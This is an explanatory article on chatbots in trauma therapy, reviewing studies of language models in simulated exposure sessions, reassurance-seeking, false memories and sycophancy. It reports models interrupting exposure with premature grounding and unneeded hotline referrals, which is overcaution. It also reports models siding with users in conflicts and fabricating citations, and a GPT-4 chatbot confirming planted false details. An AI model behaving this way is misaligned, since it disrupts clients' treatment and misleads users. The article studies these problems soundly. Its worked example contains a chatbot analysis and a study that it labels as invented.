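The therapist first explains why the client will revisit the memory, how to do it and which memory they will work on that day. The client then closes her eyes and describes the memory in the present tense, over and over, for about 30 to 45 minutes. Roughly every five minutes, the therapist asks her to rate her distress as a number. Otherwise the therapist only offers short encouragement and asks what she is thinking and feeling. In later sessions, the client concentrates on the "hotspots", the worst moments. After each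 exposure, they talk about what came up, which is called processing. For example, a client who has blamed herself for a crash for a year may notice that she had no time to brake.

A remark that is useful in one phase can be a mistake in another. BN and colleagues give the example of a therapist who calls something the client has said a powerful insight. This would be fine after the exposure, but in the middle of it, the comment pulls her out of the memory and into a discussion.

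Reassurance causes a similar problem. If a voice tells her she is safe whenever her distress peaks, she may conclude that she coped because of the voice. Grounding means directing attention to the present, such as the feel of the floor or the objects in the room. If it is used too early, it ends the distress by taking her away from the memory, as she has been doing by herself for months. Offering to talk about something else gives her permission to avoid the memory. One interruption is unlikely to ruin a course of treatment, but a client who is interrupted every time she practises may never complete the exercise.

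### What four models did in simulated sessions

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models interrupt in this way. They took 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure sessions and had four models write the therapist's next reply. Three other language models judged each reply on six points, including whether it acknowledged the client's distress, was therapeutically appropriate and followed the protocol for that phase.

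Almost every reply acknowledged the distress, with average scores between 0.91 and 1.00. The other scores were lower, especially in the more severe scenarios.

| Model | Appropriate (175 "crisis-adjacent" scenarios) | Followed protocol (same 175) | Appropriate (6 "imminent risk" scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
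| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

In one scenario, a client is reliving a crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference reply, from a model trained on the protocol, only asks for her distress rating. Qwen instead told her she was safe in the room and began a breathing exercise, while Gemini directed her attention to her feet on the floor and mentioned a crisis line. When another client recalled being held hostage, Gemini's advice was to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene and leave if possible.

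Premature grounding was the most common fault, with 173 cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 162 for Qwen and 139 for Gemini. In 274 cases, a model brought up hotlines or emergency services when the judges thought it was inappropriate, and only two of those cases were Sonnet's. Judging by the totals, a "case" seems to be one judge's verdict, so a reply that all three judges marked down would count three times.

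The paper's most striking figures, 0.22 to 0.33 for three of the four models, are also its weakest. They come from only six scenarios, with 18 verdicts per model, so 0.33 means six favourable verdicts out of 18. A later table gives Sonnet 0.33 for these scenarios instead of 0.72, although the paper's text supports 0.72.

The top category may also include scenarios that don't belong there. GPT-5.4 sorted the scenarios, and "imminent risk" was supposed to mean acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Yet the published example is the hostage memory, in which the client expresses neither. GPT-5.4 may have mistaken a violent memory for present danger, the same error the paper criticises in Gemini. If some of the other five clients were suicidal, a reply that broke off the exposure could have been correct. The 175 crisis-adjacent scenarios are better evidence, and three models still scored only 0.48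 to 0.62 on them.

Those scores depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 52% of replies as appropriate and GPT-5.4 approved 90%. BN and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that Opus was judging the replies as part of exposure therapy, while GPT-5.4 treated them as ordinary supportive conversation. The three judges agreed on false reassurance no more than chance would predict, so the study doesn't show how often it occurred. The words "you are safe" appeared in 34% of Sonnet's replies, yet the judges rated Sonnet's replies appropriate 91% of the time. Either the judges missed a serious breach of the protocol or the phrase does less harm than BN and colleagues assume.

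No clinician scored the replies, and the scenarios came from a dataset that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had generated, not from real clients. BN and colleagues had earlier compared this dataset with 200 real sessions and found that its speaking turns averaged 23 words, against 69 in real therapy, and that it reproduced the monitoring of distress poorly. The 2026 paper's method section omits what the four models were told about their role in the exposure task. The title's explanation, that safety training is to blame, is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not compare any model before and after such training.

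Their second test covered cognitive restructuring, in which a therapist helps the client question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. Cognitive processing therapy applies the same skill to beliefs about a trauma. The test's 146 exercises covered 37 topics, from mood and medication to substance use and self-harm. All four models did well, with overall scores of 0.93 to 0.96.

The researchers then added a sentence about distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises on low-risk topics such as housework and sleep. GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate fell from 92% to 71%. Sonnet usually did the exercise but added a safety message in 31% of cases, which the researchers counted against it. That seems harsh, because a therapist whose client mentions thoughts of hurting herself would be expected to ask about them before going back to the housework. Qwen and Gemini, which had often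 interrupted the exposure scenarios, hardly changed. Sonnet was the best model in the exposure scenarios but fell behind Qwen and Gemini in these exercises, although BN and colleagues describe the two tests as showing the same pattern and the same ranking of models.

### A person alone at night

Most people who describe a trauma to a chatbot do so outside a supervised exposure session. Someone who types out an assault at two in the morning has no therapist present to rate her distress, no agreed stopping point and nobody to talk to afterwards. Advice to breathe slowly and look around the room may be what she needs. Many such people have no therapist at all, since only a small proportion of people with PTSD receive an evidence-based psychotherapy, according to Lenton-Brym and colleagues. GPT-5.4's more lenient standard may be right for them.

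Caution is also reasonable when a user recounts a memory in the present tense, because "He just leaves me there" could be part of an exposure exercise or describe an emergency. An unnecessary hotline number does most users very little harm, whereas missing an emergency could lead to a death. Zaboski and colleagues worry about chatbots that soothe too readily, but they also say that discomfort is not therapeutic in itself and that a source of support that never answers would be no better.

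This defence is weaker for a client who is doing her homework. When she listens to the recordings of her account, she is alone and distressed, but this is a planned part of the treatment. If she opens ChatGPT halfway through and it leads her through a breathing exercise, she stops listening when she most needs to continue. She may then tell her therapist that ChatGPT helps her stay calm, which sounds like progress. Even a therapist who asks to see the chat would find nothing false in it, and would spot the problem only if they knew when during the recording she opened the app. By then, they can only ask her to try again.

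She could tell the chatbot at the start that she is doing an exposure exercise and wants no reassurance. That might help, but none of the studies here tested it with real clients.

### How models and clinicians conduct a conversation

While the simulated exposure sessions concerned a specialised treatment, *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) looked at more general habits. The researchers, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, sorted what therapists do into ten "moves", such as asking a question, reflecting back what the client has said, offering an interpretation or teaching a skill. Five licensed psychologists tested the categories on transcripts, and a language model then applied them on a larger scale.

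Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra each wrote the therapist's next turn after being given a real therapy session up to that point. In a second set-up, they ran whole sessions with simulated clients. The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing a clinician's session | Models running their own session |
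|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 27 | 64 | 46 |
| Reflecting or validating | 57 | 18 | 45 |
| Interpreting | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Explaining the problem or treatment | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Practising a skill | 8 | 8 | 0.3 |

Given the same conversation, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the clinicians and reflected about a third as often. They continued an exercise if the clinician had already started it, but almost never started one themselves. Much of trauma treatment consists of exercises that someone has to introduce and guide to the end.

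The interpreting row is the most relevant to chatbot analysis. When the models ran a session themselves, they offered their own hypothesis about a cause or pattern in 14% of turns, about four times the clinicians' rate. The comparison is loose because the models' clients were simulated and the clinicians' were real.

The instructions probably produced some of these differences. The models had to keep to two sentences and do one thing per turn, and they were told that a single question was enough. A clinician could reflect and then ask a question in the same turn. The clinicians also spoke aloud and could see the client, while the models had only text.

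These findings do not show that the models did worse. Baldo and colleagues aimed to describe the differences without judging them, and their transcripts came from cognitive and behavioural therapy, with no separate analysis of trauma work. They also put "what is your distress now?" and "why do you think he did that?" in the same category, although the first question helps an exposure continue and the second interrupts it.

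A chatbot's design can change these habits. When the researchers made the models choose a move from a menu before replying, the average gap between models and clinicians fell from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Describing the same moves in the prompt only reduced the gap to 7.3 points. A client who writes "act like a trauma therapist" to ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to get a reply paced like a therapist's.

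### Asking a chatbot for reassurance

Reassurance can also become an avoidance habit outside the exercises. The client who was in the crash might ask a chatbot before every drive how likely another accident is. An accurate answer calms her, and she drives. The next morning she asks again, because she has learned that driving is bearable once she has checked.

This pattern is well known in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where seeking reassurance is often a compulsion. Zaboski and colleagues report that symptoms often get worse, and treatment often works less well, when relatives keep giving reassurance. Relatives eventually get tired or refuse, but a chatbot replies immediately at any hour, and the user can rephrase the question until the answer fits the fear exactly. The chatbot may also agree with the fear itself because of sycophancy.

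The evidence that chatbots have this effect is thin, even for OCD. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. One poster's friends saw the requests for reassurance stop and thought the poster had improved, but the poster was asking ChatGPT instead. A therapist could be misled in the same way. Another poster said that reassurance from AI always helped, and a third said that ChatGPT had stopped answering. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, and people who are struggling may be more likely to post.

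*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, also describes mixed effects. ChatGPT's answers sometimes calmed the writer but left them wanting to check again. Over time, the writer also learned to recognise familiar symptoms and carry on with ordinary activities. Repeated reassurance may have slowed that learning or been part of it, and we can't tell which from a single case.

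Larger studies also leave the question open. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that patients with anxiety disorders at a German university outpatient clinic used chatbots more than other patients did and tended to find them helpful in a crisis. Anxious people may simply ask more questions, and the researchers left it to future work to determine whether chatbot use reinforces avoidance. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* covers a test of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, which included OCD but not PTSD.

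Clinicians have begun to describe the problem in their patients. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told Crisis Now that it had become more evident over the previous six to ten months. He and Ashley Golden have proposed a model in which repeated chatbot use reinforces avoidance in OCD and anxiety. These observations are of people unwell enough to seek help, so they don't measure how common the problem is.

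There is hardly any evidence for PTSD. *Psychiatry's Blind Spot*, a June 2026 commentary by Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill, lists avoidance in PTSD among the patterns a chatbot may reinforce, but offers no data on it. Sherrill also co-wrote the study of simulated exposure sessions, so the two papers are not independent. Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure, even in OCD. The idea follows from a well-supported theory, and a therapist has reason to ask about it, but nobody has shown that it happens in trauma treatment.

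For a therapist who does ask about chatbot use, Zaboski and colleagues recommend looking at the purpose of the client's questions. Hours of use would be a poor guide. A woman whose violent ex-partner has just left prison may ask about restraining orders every day because she has a real problem to solve. The crash client's question about accident statistics takes ten seconds, but she may be unable to drive without asking it.

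### Dissociation, complex PTSD and generated images

The rule against grounding during exposure has an exception for clients who dissociate, meaning that they lose touch with the room, go blank or feel that the event is happening again. A client in that state learns little from the exposure, so the therapist may ask her to open her eyes, switch to the past tense or feel the chair beneath her. The therapist decides whether to do this by watching her, but a chatbot has only her words. If she types "I'm frozen, I can't move", she could be describing either the memory or her state as she types. Grounding advice would be a mistake in the first case and sensible in the second.

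A therapist treating complex PTSD may choose to start with skills for managing emotion, which may include grounding. If they do, a chatbot that practises grounding with the client supports the plan in the early months. Once exposure begins, the chatbot may work against the plan unless someone tells it that the treatment has moved to exposure.

Some proposals would use generative AI in the exposure itself. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Exposure Therapy*, by Sherrill, Mattioli and colleagues, offers guidelines on using it to make images, videos and scripts, and to help list the feared situations that a client works through. That Sherrill also co-wrote this paper suggests he objects to chatbots that interrupt exposure rather than to AI in treatment generally.

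Researchers have also suggested using image generators for complex PTSD. Ready-made material can work for a type of trauma that many people share, such as combat, but the memories in complex PTSD are mostly individual. An image generator could cheaply produce a picture of a client's childhood kitchen during the session, with the client helping to shape it. The proposal assumes that seeing such images helps people recall distressing memories and make them part of their life story.

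The way exposure works suggests some risks in using generated images. A therapist can slow down a spoken account, but a client sees a realistic picture all at once, which could overwhelm her if she dissociates easily. Repeatedly correcting details such as the wallpaper may also become a way to avoid thinking about what happened in the room. Some events should not be depicted at all. Realistic images of child sexual abuse are illegal in many countries, so the therapist would have to keep to places and objects. The generator also has to invent whatever the client did not describe, and she may later have trouble telling the invented details from the ones she remembered.

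## Can a chatbot change what a client remembers or believes about a trauma?

A chatbot can add details to a client's memory with a question as well as with a picture. The client whose father drank might type that she remembers him coming home late, but little else. If the chatbot asks where she hid when he was drunk, it implies that she hid. She may reply that she never did. But she may also imagine herself as a girl crouching behind the sofa, and a month later be unsure whether she imagined it or remembered it.

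The evidence that chatbots can alter memories comes from experiments with a robbery video and a written article, not from therapy. The evidence about beliefs, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, is more direct because researchers have had people discuss their own conflicts with a chatbot.

### How questions and feedback alter a memory

People partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and can include things they learned later. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes the usual experiment. Participants see an event such as a car accident, then receive an account of it with some details changed, and later answer questions about what they saw. If the account mentions a yield sign where there was a stop sign, some of them remember a yield sign. The main explanation is that people use clues stored with a memory to work out whether they saw something or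 only heard about it, and sometimes get this wrong.

A single verb in a question can change what someone remembers or believes about an event. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates when the question used the verb "hit" than when it used "contacted".

Confident feedback makes such errors more likely to last. Someone who guesses usually knows that she guessed, but if the interviewer tells her she is right, she has a reason to stop doubting her answer.

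Suggestion can also produce memories of whole events. In the "lost in the mall" experiment, a quarter of the participants came to remember an invented childhood episode of getting lost in a shopping mall. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a larger replication in which 35% did, and a pooled analysis of eight studies with 423 participants that found a rate of 30.4%. The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion contained personal details and participants had to imagine the event without being shown a photograph of it. A long chatbot conversation about someone's childhood could easily contain personal details and invitations to imagine.

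### The dispute over recovered memories

Psychologists argued bitterly in the 1990s over whether therapists had been changing what their clients remembered or believed about past trauma. Many adults had reported recovering memories of childhood sexual abuse after years without them, some during therapy. Some took their parents to court, and others later withdrew their accusations and sued their therapists.

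Many trauma clinicians held that people can lose access to memories of abuse and regain it later. Their best evidence included a 1994 study by Linda Meyer Williams, who interviewed 129 women whose childhood abuse a hospital had recorded about 17 years earlier. Of these women, 38% did not report that abuse. Sceptics replied that some of them may have remembered it and preferred not to say, and that others had been very young or had forgotten it as people forget other things.

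The sceptics, many of them memory researchers such as Loftus, saw no good evidence for a special mechanism that buries terrible memories intact. They argued that therapists who used hypnosis or guided imagery, or who told clients that their symptoms pointed to forgotten abuse, could create the memories they were looking for. Clinicians answered that getting lost in a mall is common and mild, so planting a memory of it is little evidence that memories of abuse can be planted.

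Both sides could find support in *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, a 2007 study by Elke Geraerts and colleagues. The researchers looked for outside corroboration of abuse, such as another victim or a confession. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse, 37% of those who had unexpectedly recalled it outside therapy, and none of the 16 who had recovered the memory in therapy. That last group is small, and an uncorroborated memory may still be true.

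The American Psychological Association appointed three clinicians and three memory researchers, including Loftus, to settle the matter. They disagreed about much of it in their 1996 report, but agreed that most people who were sexually abused as children remember all or part of the abuse, that someone can recall abuse after forgetting it for a long time, and that people can also form convincing memories of events that never happened. There was less disagreement about technique. In 1997, the UK's Royal College of Psychiatrists advised its members to avoid using methods such as hypnosis, regression and guided imagery to recover memories of abuse.

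A chatbot can come close to those methods without anyone intending it. If a client asks whether panic, numbness and trouble with intimacy could mean that she was abused and forgot it, the chatbot may answer that these symptoms are consistent with abuse. That is true but tells her almost nothing, because they are also consistent with many other histories. If the chatbot then invites her to sit quietly and notice what images arise, she is doing guided imagery with no therapist present. Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots do this.

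### The witness-interview experiment

Chan, Loftus and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could plant false details in people's memory of a crime. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After the participants had played Pac-Man for a few minutes, the researchers split them into four groups of 50.

The control group answered no questions at this stage. A second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on to the next question without commenting. The fourth group had a generative chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and commented on each answer. If a participant accepted a false detail,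 this chatbot told them they were right and often elaborated, for instance by saying the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The researchers introduced both chatbots as police chatbots.

After another short break, everyone rated 25 statements about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and did so again a week later. Any answer on the "yes" side for one of the five planted details counted as a false memory. The table shows the share of planted details that participants in each group falsely remembered.

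| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of answers, or 1.8 false details out of five per person, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so the chat format by itself may add little. The feedback probably explains the gap between the two chatbots, although that gap is only just significant.

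The false memories from the generative chatbot had not faded after a week, but the gap between the chatbot and survey groups had roughly halved, from 14.8 percentage points to 7.6, because the other groups' errors had increased. Even the control group's rate had nearly doubled. By then everyone had answered a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and they may have got the idea from the questions.

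Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group on the first day, and remained higher a week later. Their measure runs from 0 to 3, and a false memory scores at least 1. The control group's average was 0.475, so the averages must include people with no false memories. Part of the difference in confidence therefore comes from the chatbot group having more false memories.

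The same team ran a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), with 180 people who had read an article. Those who discussed it with a misleading chatbot had more false recollections than those who read a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that the researchers tested only immediate recall and that the material had no personal meaning for the participants. No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment.

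Chatbots can also help memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), mock witnesses gave a quick first account to a chatbot that asked brief, systematic questions. These witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person. A chatbot's effect on memory seems to depend more on what it asks, and whether it supplies answers, than on its being a chatbot.

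### From a robbery video to a client's own past

The witness experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use in ways that probably made false memories more likely. The researchers wrote the false details in advance and instructed GPT-4 to confirm them, whereas ChatGPT has no such instruction. Participants also believed they were using a police system with access to evidence. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported a tattoo. Chan and colleagues name sycophancy as a critical factor, but a sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the participant's doubt instead of contradicting it. Some participants may have deferred to the supposed records without remembering anything false.

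The planted details were also trivial and concerned strangers' lives. A chatbot is unlikely to make a client doubt who assaulted her, though it might make her unsure what he said or what happened first.

Other differences could make a client more vulnerable. The participants had watched the video minutes earlier and spoke to the chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes at most, while a client may spend months discussing events from when she was five. She remembers few details that she could check a suggestion against, and she may badly want an explanation. We don't know which set of differences matters more, because nobody has tested this and planting memories of abuse would be unethical.

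### Hearing one side of a conflict

A chatbot can give a one-sided interpretation of a client's accurate memory. If she types that her husband walked out when she cried, the chatbot can't ask him why, and its sycophancy makes it more likely to take her side. It may call him emotionally abusive, or call her reaction a trauma response. Either label might be right, but her one-paragraph account is a poor basis for it.

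Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots by describing the same conflict from each side. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, paired each with a version from the other person's viewpoint, and asked only for a verdict on the writer. DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of the conflicts in its consumer chat window and in 82.3% through the connection that developers use. This was an exception, as chatbots were generally more sycophantic in consumer chat windows than through developer connections, which most researchers test. The required verdict format didn't allow "neither of you" or "I can't tell" as answers, so clearing both people may have been reasonable in some cases.

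An earlier test, *ELEPHANT* (2025), used posts by people the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models cleared an average of 42% of these writers. *FIGS* (2026) criticises other parts of that test for counting warmth as sycophancy. The criticism is fair, because a reply can acknowledge that a client is hurt without deciding who hurt her. It doesn't apply to the 42% figure, which is based on verdicts about fault.

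Rewording the question may not help much. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) worded each of 300 romantic dilemmas in eight ways, varying the grammar (a statement, a conditional, a question or a command) and whether the user assumed they were right. They gave these prompts to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The grammar made no consistent difference, and what the user implied about the situation mattered more. When the researchers followed up with "Are you sure?", the models became more likely to accept the user's premises. The size of that increase is uncertain because the automated scoring often disagreed with human scoring.

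In real conversations, chatbots often agree too readily with users, though not in most cases. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the user's partner was at fault after hearing only the user's account. The rate was 18% when users argued back and 9% when they didn't, so a client who insists on her interpretation is more likely to have it confirmed. In a test built from conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

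In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. In one group of conversations about relationships, Claude repeatedly called partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users to leave, and some ended relationships on that basis. Like Claude, the researchers had only the user's side, so they could not tell which partners really were abusive.

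A chatbot can also agree with a client who too readily excuses someone else. If she writes that her husband only grabs her when she provokes him, and asks how to stop provoking him, a chatbot that accepts her premise will give her tips on staying calm. For a client who blames herself, this may be the more dangerous form of sycophancy. The Reddit tests could not detect it because they covered only people who excused themselves.

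### Experiments on sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people that tested whether such replies change what people think. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

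Participants who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict and read a single reply. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence on their judgement, even though they trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a human. People also rated the agreeable replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

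Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the one-point difference may come from the disapproving version, which told people that they had behaved badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and they found weaker effects. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, the sycophantic chatbot did not leave users more certain of their views than the neutral one, but it did leave them slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

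People may have taken the neutral chatbot's replies as mild agreement, since Cheng and colleagues had found that people often take a neutral reply as approval. If so, Ibrahim and colleagues in effect compared strong agreement with mild agreement. It seems safe to conclude that a chatbot's stance can shift someone's view of a recent quarrel, and that disagreement may account for much of the shift measured so far.

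It is uncertain whether this carries over to trauma. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to spare participants distress, and they counted willingness to apologise as a good outcome. But feeling more in the right could be progress for a woman who has spent ten years apologising to a violent husband.

A chatbot's agreement can also make a client more confident in an idea she was unsure of. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers an explanation that does not require flattery. If a chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit the user's hypothesis and never supplies counterexamples, even a perfectly rational user will grow more confident in it. For instance, a client who asks which of her habits could come from emotional neglect will get a list of habits that could, without hearing about people who have the same habits and had kind parents. Still, the client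 might have become certain without the chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) makes this point about users who develop delusions, because researchers have not yet separated a chatbot's influence from the course the illness would have taken anyway.

### Why the therapist's review can come too late

By the time a therapist reads a chat, the client may have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 instances in which users had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. If a client emails her father on Saturday to accuse him of abuse, her therapist can help with what follows on Tuesday, but her father will already have read the email. The client may also discuss less in the session. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly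 that they had already talked it through enough, though the effect was small and they were thinking of a conversation with a friend, partner or relative, not a therapist.

A client's new belief is easier to correct than an action they have already taken, such as sending an email. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants whom a chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. This reversed their new beliefs, but the correction came minutes after the first conversation and the claims could be checked. A therapist may be dealing with a conclusion about the client's mother that the client reached months ago and that nobody can check.

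Memories are even harder to correct, but it is sometimes possible. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues planted false childhood memories in volunteers, then undid most of them by explaining how family stories and repeated questioning can create memories (*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, 2021). The volunteers' true memories largely survived. However, the researchers knew which events they had invented, whereas neither the therapist nor the client knows whether the girl behind the sofa is real. The therapist may be able to tell from the full chat log who mentioned hiding first, but not whether the client remembered it before then.

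If the client later gives evidence in court, the timing matters even more. Opposing lawyers can ask what the chatbot suggested to her, and no explanation from the therapist will restore the account she would have given before those suggestions.

### Dismissing a true disclosure

A therapist who knows this research could make the opposite mistake. If a client says that her uncle abused her and that she worked it out while talking to ChatGPT, the therapist may conclude that ChatGPT gave her the idea. The client might mean that a memory surfaced during the chats. Perhaps more often, she means that she had always remembered what her uncle did but had never called it abuse, or had never told anyone. The 1996 report found that most people abused as children remember at least part of the abuse, so the second reading deserves at least as much attention as the first.

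A client might have good reasons to tell a chatbot first. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* that people often tell chatbots things they can't tell others because they fear being judged. If her therapist then reacts with suspicion, she learns that the fear was justified. She may not raise the subject again, and if the uncle still sees her younger cousins, they remain at risk.

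A wrong detail is also weak evidence that the event didn't happen. In the witness experiment, everyone who remembered a tattoo that wasn't there had watched a real armed robbery.

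## Which parts of a chatbot's analysis can a clinician check?

One chatbot reply can contain an accurate quotation, a doubtful diagnosis and a guess about someone's childhood. A therapist who accepts or rejects the whole reply will usually be wrong about part of it. It makes more sense to split it into single claims and ask what could show each one to be false. Researchers evaluate AI-written text in a similar way. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, broke AI-written explanations into single claims and checked them one at a time.

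### Matching each claim to a check

Quotations and summaries are the easiest to check, because the therapist can compare them with the journal entry, session notes or transcript. The therapist has to look both for statements in the summary that the source doesn't support and for important things in the source that the summary leaves out. This takes minutes for a page of writing but is hardly practical for three months of chats. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Psychological Association's psychotherapy division (Division 29), recommends that tools link each statement to the passage it came from. A perfect match shows that the chatbot repeated the client's account correctly, but the account itself may still be inaccurate.

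A diagnostic statement needs two checks. The therapist can look up the criteria in the ICD-11 or the DSM-5-TR, the current American manual, to see whether the symptoms the chatbot names would be enough for the diagnosis. The therapist can then use a structured interview to find out whether the client has those symptoms. For PTSD, many clinicians use the CAPS-5 to ask about each of the 20 DSM symptoms and rate its severity. The result can depend on the manual, because unwanted, distressing memories of a crash can count as re-experiencing in the DSM-5-TR, but the ICD-11 requires the client to feel that the crash is happening again.

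For a research claim, the therapist has to find the paper, check whether it reports what the chatbot says, and decide whether its participants resemble the client. Cooper and colleagues describe fabricated citations as a characteristic failure of language models, not a rare one. Newer models may fabricate less often. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's latest model, says the model's fabrication rate is down by more than two thirds. A real paper that the chatbot has misdescribed is harder to catch than an invented one because a search for the title will find it.

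Predictions can only be tested by waiting, and only if someone has written down beforehand what would count as being wrong.

A clinician can't check a chatbot's claims about events the client doesn't remember, or about the motives of absent people, by rereading the client's journal. The chatbot wrote these claims to fit the journal, so a good fit isn't evidence that they are true. For a forgotten event, a hospital record or a sister's recollection may help.

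### A worked example

The journal entry and the analysis below are invented, and so is the study that the analysis cites. The client is the woman who freezes when her partner, here called Dan, raises his voice. She writes:

> Dan shouted about the gas bill on Tuesday and I froze by the sink again. Afterwards I didn't know how long I'd been standing there. I felt about eight. Dad used to come home late and the whole house went quiet. I don't remember much else from then. Dan has taken my car keys until I calm down, so I missed choir.

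She pastes this into a chatbot and asks what it means. The analysis has five sentences:

> You freeze every time Dan shouts, and on Tuesday you felt about eight years old. Losing track of time shows that you have the dissociative subtype of PTSD. A 2019 study found that 80% of adults who freeze during arguments had a parent who drank. If you start exposure therapy now, your symptoms will get worse. You freeze because your father did something frightening when he was drunk, and you have since blocked it out. Dan only shouts because he is afraid of losing you.

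Two of the sentences make two claims each, so there are seven to check.

| Claim | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She felt about eight years old | Compare with the entry | Accurate |
| She freezes every time Dan shouts | Compare with the entry | Overstated, as she wrote "again" |
| She has the dissociative subtype of PTSD | DSM-5-TR criteria, then an interview | Not established |
| 80% of adults who freeze in arguments had a parent who drank | Ask for the reference and look for the paper | Rejected, as there is no such paper |
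| Exposure therapy will make her worse | Follow her symptoms during treatment | Unknown for now |
| Her father did something frightening that she has blocked out | None in the text | Cannot be verified |
| Dan shouts because he is afraid of losing her | None in the text | Cannot be verified |

"Every time" is an overstatement that turns a few incidents into a rule about her. The therapist can check it by asking when she last argued with Dan and didn't freeze.

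The DSM-5-TR defines the dissociative subtype as full PTSD with persistent or recurrent depersonalisation (feeling detached from one's own mind or body) or derealisation (feeling that the surroundings are unreal). Losing track of time once doesn't meet either description, and six lines in a journal aren't enough to show that she has PTSD. The chatbot could still be right even though its reasons are poor, so the therapist has good reason to ask whether she often loses time and what it is like.

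Even if the 2019 study were real, its 80% figure would mean little without the same figure for adults who don't freeze. If 80% of them also had a parent who drank, the study would show no link between a parent's drinking and freezing. No percentage could show what caused the freezing in her case.

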